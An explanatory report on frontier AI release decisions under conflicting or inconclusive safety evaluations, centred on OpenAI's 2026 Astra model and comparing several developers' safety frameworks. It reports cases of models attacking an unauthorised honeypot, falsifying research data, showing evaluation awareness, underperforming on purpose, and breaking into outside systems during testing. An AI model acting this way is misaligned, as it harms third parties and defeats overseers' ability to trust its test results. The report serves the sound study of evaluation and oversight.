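# Deciding whether to release a frontier AI model when its safety evaluations conflict or are inconclusive

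## What a release decision is and what evidence it rests on

A release decision is a developer's choice about whether to make an AI model available and, if so, to whom and with which safeguards. This report covers frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Before a release, these companies run safety evaluations, which are tests and studies of a model's dangerous capabilities, its behaviour, and the safeguards (refusal training, misuse classifiers, monitoring, access limits) that reduce the harm it can do. Developers often have to decide even though the results conflict or are inconclusive.

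OpenAI faced such a decision in August 2026 over Astra, an unreleased model. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the highest level of cyber capability in its safety policy. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or can plan and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target when given only a goal. OpenAI's evidence was a few days of strong internal test results and the opinion of experts, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* noted that the assessment was preliminary. OpenAI paused the internal work on Astra that did not meet its stricter security rules, and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*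 (2026) reported that the company would slow development until the right safeguards were in place. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), and released the model with restrictions two days later.

### Three questions and the tests that answer them

A developer needs to know what the model can do, what it tends to do, and whether its safeguards hold when people try to bypass them. These need separate tests, because a reassuring result on one can hide a bad result on another. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues showed this with four older models in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025). They measured each model's knowledge on weapons-related chemistry questions, then rewrote the questions as openly dangerous requests and counted how often the model complied.

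| Model | Correct answers | Compliance with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| o1 (OpenAI) | 70–75% | below 15% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 55% | below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 45% | below 15% |

OpenAI's o1 looks the same as GPT-4o on knowledge alone and the same as Gemini on compliance alone, although a failure of o1's safeguards would expose far more knowledge than a failure of Gemini's would. The exercise was a demonstration, because the team had no access to the models without their safeguards and its cut-offs (60% correct, 20% compliance) were arbitrary.

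Developers publish a safety framework, a policy on which risks they test for and what they do about the results. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from December 2023. A framework contains capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the developer must strengthen its safeguards. In biology, for example, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known severe threat. One way to reach "Critical" is to enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. Developers release a model with a system card, a document that reports their evaluations and their reasons for release. Most of the examples below come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

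Three kinds of test bear on what a model can do:

- Automated benchmarks are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. OpenAI's TroubleshootingBench has 156 questions about errors in laboratory procedures. Twelve PhD-level experts took the test, and OpenAI set its indicative threshold at the 80th-percentile expert score, 36.4%. Astra scored 48.44%. Benchmarks are cheap to repeat, but they are stand-ins for the real task, and they saturate: once models score near the top, the test no longer separates them.
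- In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous work out of the model, or set it loose on a realistic target under supervision. This comes closer to the real threat, at the price of fewer runs and more reliance on judgement.
- Human uplift trials compare people who attempt a task with the model's help and people who attempt it without. They measure most directly whether a novice gains anything, and they are slow. OpenAI drew on earlier laboratory studies of this kind for Astra's biology rating, and noted that further ones could still change it.

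Alignment tests measure how a model tends to behave. Evaluators create a situation in which misbehaviour would give the model an advantage and count how often it misbehaves. OpenAI took very hard tasks from a hacking benchmark and placed a second target, a "honeypot", in nearby infrastructure that the model had no permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, mounted a substantial attack on the honeypot in 55.4% of runs at maximum reasoning effort, while Astra never did. OpenAI also replayed 54,218 past internal coding tasks with each model, and an automated monitor flagged 34 of Astra's responses for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 of Sol's.

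To test safeguards, people or automated attackers try jailbreaks, prompts that aim to get round a model's refusals. *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests on OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreaks, and Sol refused 59%. A determined attacker will try more than once, so OpenAI also measures how often a model refuses every one of a given number of attempts, which is a much harder standard. For illustration, if each attempt independently had a 91.5% chance of being refused, the model would refuse all of ten attempts about 41% of the time, though real attempts are not independent.

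Outside organisations can run any of these tests. For Astra, the security company Irregular tested cyber capabilities, the nonprofit SecureBio tested biology, and Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute tested alignment. Outsiders bring tests that the developer did not write, but they often have less time and access.

They may also work on a different version of the model. A checkpoint is a version saved at one point in training, and several checkpoints can share a name. SecureBio tested one Astra checkpoint with its refusals in place and a "helpful-only" one without them, while Apollo had a near-final version. Strictly, a result describes only the checkpoint tested. A Future of Life Institute comparison of eight developers' 2025 models lists only four developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai) as having run the final round of testing on the released version. The same comparison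 lists tests of a model's ability to do AI research for three of the eight, and no tests of biological, cyber, research or scheming risks for DeepSeek's R1 or Alibaba's Qwen3-Max.

### Why a capability test gives a lower bound

Completing a task shows that a model can do it, but failing shows only that the model failed with the tools, prompts and number of attempts it was given. Elicitation, evaluators' effort to draw out a model's full ability, can matter more than the choice of model. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, cite a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error. Another team then gave the same model better scaffolding, the software that supplies a model with tools and structures its work, and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several.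 Treating the first score as the model's upper limit would have understated its performance by a factor of twenty.

Refusals can also hide ability. One of OpenAI's biology tests has 60 questions on hands-on laboratory knowledge, with an indicative threshold of 48 correct answers (80%). Astra got 38 right (63.33%), but it refused or sidestepped many of the questions. When OpenAI counted all of those as correct, the score rose to 54 (90%). So Astra left about 16 questions without a full answer, and it would have reached the threshold by getting ten of them right. That seems likely, since it got 38 of the other 44 right, unless the questions it refused were much harder.

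Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations cannot establish an upper bound on a model's capabilities, because nobody has a principled way to tell when elicitation is complete. They allow an exception in principle for misuse, where evaluators need only be better than attackers at getting dangerous work out of the model. If evaluators fail even with a version that has no refusals, or with the ability to fine-tune the model on the dangerous task, then attackers without those advantages will probably fail too. This is the strongest argument that a developer can sometimes rule out a threshold, meaning show with stated confidence that the model has not reached it. OpenAI reasoned along these lines in biology. It included helpful-only versions in its tests for the Critical threshold, and none of the four current tests produced a result above the cutoff.

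The exception no longer holds if attackers steal the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), since they can then fine-tune it themselves. It also doesn't cover a model that acts on its own, which might use abilities that no evaluator found or underperform on purpose during the test. Alignment tests are similarly limited, because a clean record may mean only that the model recognized the test, even though an attack on a honeypot is evidence of a bad tendency. OpenAI gave much the same caution about Astra's clean record.

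A success can also mislead if the test does not measure what it seems to. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known browser-engine flaws into attacks. In one task, it failed with the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and succeeded with that. OpenAI suspected that exposure to old vulnerabilities had inflated the score, so it built a second set of tasks from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra again did much better than Sol.

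### Conflicting and inconclusive results

Two evaluations conflict when their results, taken at face value, support different answers to the same safety question. The Critical cyber threshold depends on whether a model can defeat hardened targets, meaning systems with strong defences. In Irregular's tests on real software and hardware, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's experts saw two such attacks. In one, Astra built a working attack on a widely used browser in 29 hours. The experts then found that the build they had tested lacked some of the usual protections, and Astra adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. In the other, it broke the defences of an operating-system kernel within 12 hours.

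An evaluation is inconclusive when its result is consistent with the model being either safe or unsafe. Apollo Research gave Astra a simulated research task in which it could falsify data. Astra did so in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But Apollo had only three days, and at the highest reasoning effort, Astra's written reasoning showed evaluation awareness, a recognition that it was being tested, in 50.6% of samples. Astra's low rate could therefore mean that it is well behaved, or that it behaves well when it suspects a test. Apollo did not consider the low rates substantial evidence either way.

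When evaluations conflict, the developer has to find out why the results differ or decide which to trust. There may be nothing to reconcile if a result is inconclusive, and the developer then has to choose between getting better evidence and deciding without it.

### Misses and false alarms

A developer can make two kinds of error with any rule for interpreting its test results. It can pass a dangerous model, which is a miss, or flag a safe one, which is a false alarm. With a given set of tests, reducing one kind of error generally increases the other.

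Suppose that 100 models come up for release and 10 of them are dangerous (the numbers here are invented). A moderate rule flags 8 of the dangerous models and 18 of the 90 safe ones, so it makes 2 misses and 18 false alarms. A stricter rule flags 9 dangerous models and 36 safe ones. It prevents one more miss but causes 18 more false alarms, so it is worth adopting only if a miss does more than 18 times the damage of a false alarm. OpenAI made this kind of choice when it counted Astra's refusals in biology as correct answers, which makes a miss less likely and a false alarm more likely.

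The two errors harm different people, and much of the harm from a miss falls on outsiders. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists incidents from 2026 in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into other organisations' systems. These happened during testing, so they were not strictly misses, but the affected organisations had no part in the developers' decisions. People harmed by a dangerous model on general release would likewise have had no part in the decision to release it.

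A false alarm first hurts the developer, which loses revenue and ground to competitors. When Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in late November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote of "costly delays", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The company also put off training its next model by six weeks, a long delay in a field where only a few months often separate the leading American companies, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. False alarms also hurt users. OpenAI warned that Astra's safety checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including that of security staff trying to find flaws before attackers do.

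A developer therefore soon loses money from a false alarm, while much of the harm from a miss falls on others, perhaps much later. If it considered only its own losses, it would lean towards release. The risk of legal liability and damage to its reputation pushes it towards caution, though it is hard to say how strongly.

### The possible outcomes

A release decision can end in any of five ways:

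- Full release: anyone can use the model, with no safeguards beyond the developer's usual ones. This fits a model that is clearly below every capability threshold.
- Release with safeguards: the model is generally available, but with added protections that match its capabilities. Astra came with stronger refusal training and a monitor that can stop unauthorised actions.
- Limited release: only chosen users get access, or the developer withholds some functions from everyone else. Astra was the first model that OpenAI planned to release at the Critical level, as Fortune (2026) reported, and at first only a small group of testers could use it for advanced cyber work.
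- Delay: the developer postpones the release until it has better evidence or better safeguards. OpenAI held back parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks for this reason.
- Cancellation: the developer gives up the release. The usual example is GPT-6.1 Astra, in September 2026, though outsiders cannot always tell a cancellation from a long delay. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns* (2026) used the stronger word, while KTVU wrote that OpenAI had halted the rollout after its researchers raised concerns.

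A developer can combine several of these options for one model. OpenAI chose to delay Astra, then release it generally with added safeguards, while limiting the most dangerous functions to a small group.

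## Who decides, and what the published safety frameworks require

A developer makes release decisions under a safety framework that it wrote and can revise. The frameworks differ in who assesses the model, who decides, who can block a release, and what the developer must do when the evidence is mixed or missing. They can be compared using a hypothetical case in which a new model scores below the biology threshold on two tests and above it on a third, and a laboratory study of whether it helps novices is still running.

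### Anthropic: from fixed levels to argued cases

Anthropic first published its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Over nine versions, the policy has come to rely less on fixed tests and lists of safeguards and more on written arguments about risk. Comparing versions 2.2 and 3.4 shows the effects of this shift.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was in effect from May 2025 until February 2026. It groups safeguards into AI Safety Level (ASL) standards. ASL-2 is the baseline. ASL-3 adds stronger protection against misuse and against theft of the model's weights, and is required for models that reach certain capability thresholds. One threshold is the ability to significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use biological or chemical weapons.

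Anthropic could release a model in two situations. Either the model was "sufficiently far" below the thresholds, or the ASL-3 safeguards were in place and a further assessment had found that the model did not need the next level up. To show that a model was far enough below a threshold, Anthropic's staff had to do four things:

- Make a compelling case that they had identified the most likely and most serious ways in which the model could cause harm.
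- Run tests that gave strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills, and check that the low scores did not come from flaws in the tests.
- Show that researchers could not get useful dangerous work out of a version without safety training, even with the resources of a realistic attacker.
- Forecast informally how much the results might improve before the next full round of testing.

The staff put all this in a Capability Report. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then made the decision. Before going ahead, they had to share the decision with the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board, but neither had a vote under this procedure.

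If the staff could not make their case, Anthropic had to treat the model as though it had passed the threshold (a precautionary determination). In the invented case, the staff would have to explain why the high score on the third test was misleading, even though the other two scores were low. If they could not, the model would need ASL-3 safeguards. An unfinished study would not help the case for release. A footnote adds that there may be a long period in which the company cannot show that models are close to a threshold but cannot rule it out, and so applies the stronger safeguards.

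Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026 and appears to be the latest. Its central document is the Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. Each report covers all of the company's publicly available models and some that it uses only internally. For each threat, it describes the evidence, the safeguards and the remaining risk. Anthropic then has to explain whether the benefits justify the risks. Version 2.2 did not require Anthropic to weigh benefits against risks for each decision, because its safeguards were supposed to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

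Risk Reports do not accompany each release, but Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model it considers significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed publicly. It can release a model with smaller improvements between reports without one, so whether a new model requires an analysis depends largely on what the company counts as significant.

The new standard of evidence is a "strong argument". In biology, for example, a developer should make a strong argument that its model will not make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, whether they use the model or steal it. Anthropic recommends this standard to the whole industry and expects to meet it in biology, but does not commit to meeting it unconditionally. It reasons that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest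 protections would set the pace. It firmly commits only to keeping protections at least as strong as its present ASL-3 safeguards, publishing the Risk Reports, and following a few further rules that depend on what its competitors do.

Under version 3.4, Anthropic's experts assess the risks and draft the report, and colleagues check it for weak methods and gaps in the evidence. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to release. The officer's duties include approving release decisions, which suggests that both must agree, though the procedure has no explicit rule for disagreements. The board and the Trust now learn of the decision after the chief executive and the officer have approved the report. Their approval is required only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose.

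Version 3.4 has no general rule requiring Anthropic to treat a model as having passed a threshold when the company cannot show that it hasn't. In the invented case, the Risk Report would discuss the high score and the unfinished study, and the two decision-makers would judge whether the argument was still strong enough. For biology, the practical difference may be small, since Anthropic has promised to keep its ASL-3 protections. It matters more for newer threats, such as AI that automates AI research, where the company has not fixed the safeguards in advance. For that threat, Anthropic recommends "very high evidentiary standards", partly because the AI systems might have manipulated the evidence about themselves.

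The 2023 version of Anthropic's policy relied on tests specified in advance, which a model had to pass with a safety buffer covering a sixfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power and better algorithms. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced these tests with a requirement to argue that the model was far enough from the threshold. It explained that predefined tests may miss new risks or signal danger too early, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them in advance. In February 2026, it also stopped listing specific safeguards for future capability levels because it had found such lists too rigid.

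On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the second step, Anthropic (2026) said it had determined that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, which was the relevant threshold at the time. But it added that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". It therefore published a separate report on the risk that the model would sabotage the company's work, rather than rely on those assessments alone. So for this threshold, Anthropic had begun to argue from the overall risk before it rewrote the policy.

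### OpenAI: an advisory group and a chief executive

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) separates advice from decision more clearly. A release goes through these steps:

1. Staff run automated tests, each with an "indicative threshold", a score fixed in advance that suggests the model may have reached a capability threshold. The 36.4% mark on TroubleshootingBench is an example. They put the results in a Capabilities Report.
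2. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of leaders from across the company, reads the report. It can determine that the model has reached the threshold, determine that it has not, or recommend a "deep dive". A deep dive can include expert red-teaming, laboratory studies and tests by outside organisations.
3. If the model has reached a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways in which severe harm could come about, the evidence that each safeguard works, and the risk that remains.
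4. The group can recommend release, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose stronger ones or a narrower release.
5. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group cannot block a release. The company's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, who settles the group's position if necessary. Leadership can reject the group's advice or decide without it, and the Preparedness Framework states that the group has no power to "filibuster". The board of directors can reverse a decision, and its Safety and Security Committee can demand reports. However, the board does not have to approve a release beforehand, so it can stop one only if it learns of the problem and acts in time.

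When evidence is mixed, OpenAI's framework calls for "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", including how sound the tests were. In the invented case, the group could comply by recommending a wait for the laboratory study, treating the high score as decisive, or concluding that the test was flawed. The framework is more definite about models that underperform on purpose. OpenAI proposes either to find a testing method that overcomes the problem or to assume a cautious upper estimate of the model's ability.

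The group depends on OpenAI's preparedness team to run the tests. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded this team in July 2026, but OpenAI said the team still existed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

Under its April 2025 framework, OpenAI must halt further development of a model with Critical capability until it has specified safeguards and security standards for that level. If it only forecasts that a model will become Critical, it must add extra safeguards during development, but the halt does not clearly apply. For 25 days, OpenAI suspected that Astra was Critical but had not confirmed it. Its partial pause was consistent with the requirement for extra safeguards, but the framework does not make clear whether an unresolved suspicion also required it to halt the rest of Astra's development.

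OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical. On 18 August, it announced that it was rewriting the document, which it thought no longer fitted the systems it was building (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Two weeks later, OpenAI rated Astra Critical under the existing framework and set out the safeguards for that level in the same announcement. The company therefore wrote part of the standard for its first Critical model while it was preparing to release that model. This may have made the safeguards fit the model better, but it meant that outsiders could not check the decision against a standard published earlier.

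The company does not appear to have published the new framework since. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described some new practices. The company now uses safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A model also needs a safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and another before public release. OpenAI wrote that the resulting determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group. This wording is looser than the 2025 framework, under which the group reviews every covered release, but a short public summary may not reflect a change in the rules.

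OpenAI now requires monitoring during all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and no longer waits for evidence that a particular model is dangerous. The rule follows an incident in which an unreleased OpenAI model, during testing, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was not monitoring the model at the time because it had underestimated what the model could do, according to Constantin's report of the chief scientist's account. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost, even for models that are safe.

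### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, like OpenAI's framework, uses early tests. Staff set an alert threshold below each capability threshold to get some warning before a model reaches the capability threshold. An alert leads to a closer assessment, and if the model has reached the capability threshold, staff write a safety case. A governance body must find the safety case adequate before the company releases the model. That body has more power than OpenAI's advisory group, although it is still part of the company. In the invented case, the high score could set off an alert even though the other two were low.

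Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (February 2025) starts from catastrophic scenarios and identifies the abilities each would require. If a model would uniquely enable someone to carry out such a scenario, Meta stops development. If the model would help significantly without making the scenario possible, Meta does not release it until safeguards have reduced the risk. Internal and external experts contribute to the assessment, and senior decision-makers review it. Meta wrote that the science of evaluation was not yet robust enough to give definitive numerical measures of risk, so it treats test results as evidence for a judgement. The senior decision-makers would therefore have to decide the invented case themselves, because the framework does not prescribe an answer.

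xAI took the opposite course in its *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025, which contains numerical conditions for release. To limit misuse, a model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 of a set of restricted queries, for example about biological weapons. To limit the risk of losing control of a model, it must lie less than half the time on MASK, a public test of honesty. Outsiders can easily understand these limits, but the limits show how much depends on the choice of number and test. A model that lied 49% of the time would pass. The misuse limit also concerns refusals rather than ability, so the conflicting biology scores in the invented case would not affect it at all. A highly capable model could meet the limit and still help an attacker who found a reliable way round its refusals.

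### The EU Code of Practice

The frameworks above are company policies. In the European Union, the AI Act also imposes legal duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. These developers can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

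The code requires a signatory to define in advance what level of risk it will accept for each kind of severe harm, with a safety margin for uncertainties such as weak elicitation. The signatory can go ahead only if it determines that the risks are acceptable. If they are not, it must take measures such as withholding, restricting or withdrawing the model, or adding safeguards, and then assess the risks again.

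Developers still set the criteria and make the first decision, and they do not need the Commission's permission before a release. But the Commission can demand information, and since August 2026 it has had the power to make a developer restrict or withdraw a model that breaches the Act. The companies' own frameworks give no outside body comparable power.

OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to meet its duties under the code and under a Californian law on frontier AI, and said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach. The Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, while the Frontier Governance Framework sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. A risk that is too small for the Preparedness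 Framework can therefore still fall under the Frontier Governance Framework.

If the remaining risk is above the acceptable level, OpenAI will not release the model unless it adds safeguards that reduce the risk enough. When it accepts a risk, it records its reasons and the foreseeable conditions under which they would no longer hold. As an example of a safety margin, it cites its past practice of treating models as having reached a threshold when it could not rule this out, but it gives no size for the margin. It notes that a high score on some tests does not establish that a model has reached a threshold. In the invented case, the high score and the unfinished study would both be reasons for stronger safeguards, but the company would still have to judge how strong to make them.

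OpenAI's framework includes almost no pre-release tests for harmful manipulation, such as using a model to interfere in elections. The company is still in the early stages of finding a way to assess this, and expects monitoring after release to work better than testing beforehand for many of these risks. That may be right, since influence operations depend on how people use a model at scale. But it means the company accepts the risk with little direct evidence about the new model, and relies on noticing harm soon enough to respond.

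### Vague standards and outdated tests

Critics object, with good reason, that the frameworks leave both the standard of evidence and the authority to decide too open. The terms "strong argument", "holistic judgment" and "acceptable" have no fixed meaning, so two developers could look at the same results, make opposite decisions and both comply with their frameworks. Anthropic acknowledges that one developer's view of good risk assessment may be very different from another's, and writes that the best solution is probably for third parties to decide which arguments are adequate.

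At Anthropic and OpenAI, the chief executive has a decisive say over release but also answers for the company's revenue, which suffers sooner from delaying a safe model than from releasing a dangerous one. An independent check is most valuable when evaluation results are unclear, because the decision-maker can then release or withhold the model without openly breaking a rule. Anthropic will commission an outside review about once a year, but it covers only whether the company followed its procedures, not whether its decisions were right.

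Developers reply, with some reason, that fixed tests go out of date. Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench shows how quickly a test can stop being informative. Fixed schedules can also make testing worse. Anthropic's first policy required a round of evaluations every three months. The company extended the interval to six months after finding that the schedule led its teams to test often rather than well.

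Fixed rules make it easier to see when a developer has broken them. In October 2024, Anthropic listed its own lapses under its first safety policy. It had completed one round of evaluations three days late. Some of its tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, and in one area it had not designed them to show the required sixfold buffer. The company judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and it loosened several of the rules. Because the rules were specific, employees and outsiders could see exactly where it had fallen short. If a policy requires only a strong argument, critics have no missed deadline or margin to point to and must show that the argument is weak, often without access to the evidence.

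Developers can also change a threshold as their models approach it, which makes the threshold less of a limit. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Two of them revised the definition of the threshold for automated AI research, which the company admits has been hard to pin down. Under version 3.4, a model would reach the threshold only if overall progress sped up dramatically or if models could replace the company's entire research staff at a competitive cost. It would not be enough for AI tools to make progress much faster than it would otherwise have been, because Anthropic reasons that if other factors are slowing progress, the overall pace may stay the same. The board approves such changes and the company publishes them.

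The developers' reply is a good argument against fixing the tests years in advance, but a much weaker one against fixing what happens when the evidence falls short. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy let staff choose and replace their tests, but required stronger safeguards by default if they could not make the case that the model didn't need them. Someone still has to decide whether the case is good enough, but the default fixes what happens when there is doubt, which a general appeal to the totality of the evidence does not.

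The table compares the frameworks in the versions described above.

| Framework | Who assesses | Who decides | Who can block a release | Mixed or missing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (May 2025) | Staff, in a Capability Report | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The same two; the board and the Trust hear of the decision first | Act as though the model has passed the threshold |
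| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Staff, in a Risk Report | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The same two; also the board and the Trust if the case relies heavily on other companies' risks | No general default; judge the overall argument |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Staff and the Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a designated person | The decision-maker; the board can reverse the decision | Holistic judgement; the group can recommend further study |
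| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Staff, in a safety case if the model reaches a threshold | Internal governance body | The same body | Closer assessment after an alert |
| Meta (February 2025) | Internal and external experts | Senior decision-makers | The same people | Judgement, with test results as one input |
| xAI (August 2025) | xAI | xAI | xAI | Numerical limits on specified tests |
| EU Code of Practice (July 2025) | Developer | Developer, by its own acceptance criteria | Developer; the Commission can intervene under the AI Act | Safety margin; no release until the developer finds the risk acceptable |

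## Checking whether two evaluations really disagree

Most of the frameworks leave someone to judge mixed evidence, but evidence often looks mixed only because the tests differed in some detail. In the invented biology case, two scores were low and one was high. Before staff decide which to believe, they should check whether the tests:

1. addressed the same question
2. used the same checkpoint
3. had the same safeguards switched on
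4. used the same elicitation
5. scored the results in the same way
6. differ by more than chance would produce
7. measure what they seem to measure.

Checking in this order saves work. The comparisons up to scoring need only good records, while ruling out chance may take more runs, and an invalid test may need replacing. Calculating whether chance explains a gap between two scores is also pointless if one of them came from an older version of the model.

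### The same question

Two tests on the same subject can measure different abilities. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, reports that the model had become better at finding software flaws but was far behind Claude Mythos 5, a stronger Anthropic model, at exploiting them. These results look contradictory only if both are treated as measures of a single "cyber capability". Anthropic set its safeguards accordingly, allowing Opus 5 to look for flaws in source code, which helps defenders, but blocking the same search in compiled programs, which attackers do more often.

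Evaluations can also differ in their targets. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, "The Last Ones", which would take a person about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model to complete it. The network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks, but could not say whether it could attack well-defended ones. A finding by another evaluator that the model failed against a well-defended network would not contradict AISI's result.

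Staff can find such mismatches by writing one sentence stating what each result shows, including the target, the attacker's resources and what counted as success, and comparing that sentence with the capability threshold's wording. If no test matches the threshold, the developer needs another test. AISI, for example, is building networks with active defences.

### The same checkpoint

Opus 5's system card, like Astra's, combines results from several versions of the model. Unless otherwise stated, Anthropic reports results for the final version with its safeguards. But AISI tested a pre-release version, and Anthropic analyzed the internal activity of an even earlier one. To look for deliberate underperformance, Anthropic used transcripts from three versions: 500 of biology and chemistry tests from a version without safeguards, 200 of cyber tests from the final model, and 150 of AI research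 tests from a near-final one.

A later checkpoint of a model can do things that an earlier one could not. Mythos Preview at first failed to complete AISI's other simulated network attack, "Cooling Tower". According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a newer checkpoint completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's two evaluations would seem to contradict each other to someone who knew only the model's name.

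The best remedy is to rerun the test on the version the developer intends to release. If that would take too long, staff can run a small sample of the tasks on both versions. Similar scores make it more likely, though not certain, that the older results still apply. When AISI compared Opus 5 with four other Anthropic models, it reran its tests on the release versions of those four but had only a pre-release version of Opus 5.

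### The same safeguards

OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace software, with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions that could lead to mistakes such as unauthorised purchases. It ran the tests with and without a confirmation policy, a set of instructions that tells the model when to get the user's approval. OpenAI reports these rates of misaligned outcomes:

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
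|---|---|---|
| Without the confirmation policy | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| With the confirmation policy | 8.0% | 3.0% |

Sol's rate is more than five times Astra's without the policy, but less than three times with it. Comparing Sol without the policy to Astra with it would exaggerate the improvement to more than sixfold. Both rows are useful because the top row shows more of the model's own tendencies, and the bottom row is closer to what users will encounter.

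When two evaluations use different safeguards, the developer should run the test in both configurations and label each result with the configuration used. Anthropic did this with an automated audit of Opus 5, in which one AI model probes another in simulated scenarios. It repeated part of the audit with the released product's classifiers, which can end a conversation or pass it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The system with these protections scored worse than Opus 5 alone on several measures, including willingness to help with prohibited cyberattacks, because Opus 4.8 answered some of the requests and is less well aligned. Anthropic still considered the full system safer, since Opus 4.8 is less capable and can give an attacker less help. The audit mostly measured willingness to do harm, but the release decision also depends on how much harm the model could do.

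Developers also sell the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers one model in two configurations, and Fable has extra protections for general use. A jailbreak that fails on Fable may therefore work on Mythos.

### The same elicitation

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark unrelated to safety, gives an unusually clear example. It consists of puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. ARC Prize published both results on the same day. With the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The Provider Adapter harness preserved Astra's hidden reasoning between moves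 and condensed long histories.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores also come from different levels of reasoning effort. The gap between the harnesses is 36 points when both use maximum effort and 45 when both use high effort. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra's comparable score is 62.7%.

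OpenAI had already investigated Sol's low score, as *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes. Staff read the records of Sol's games and found that the harness deleted its private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When staff kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of dropping them, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. The same procedure works for safety evaluations. Evaluators can read the transcripts, find the setting that differs, change it and run the test again.

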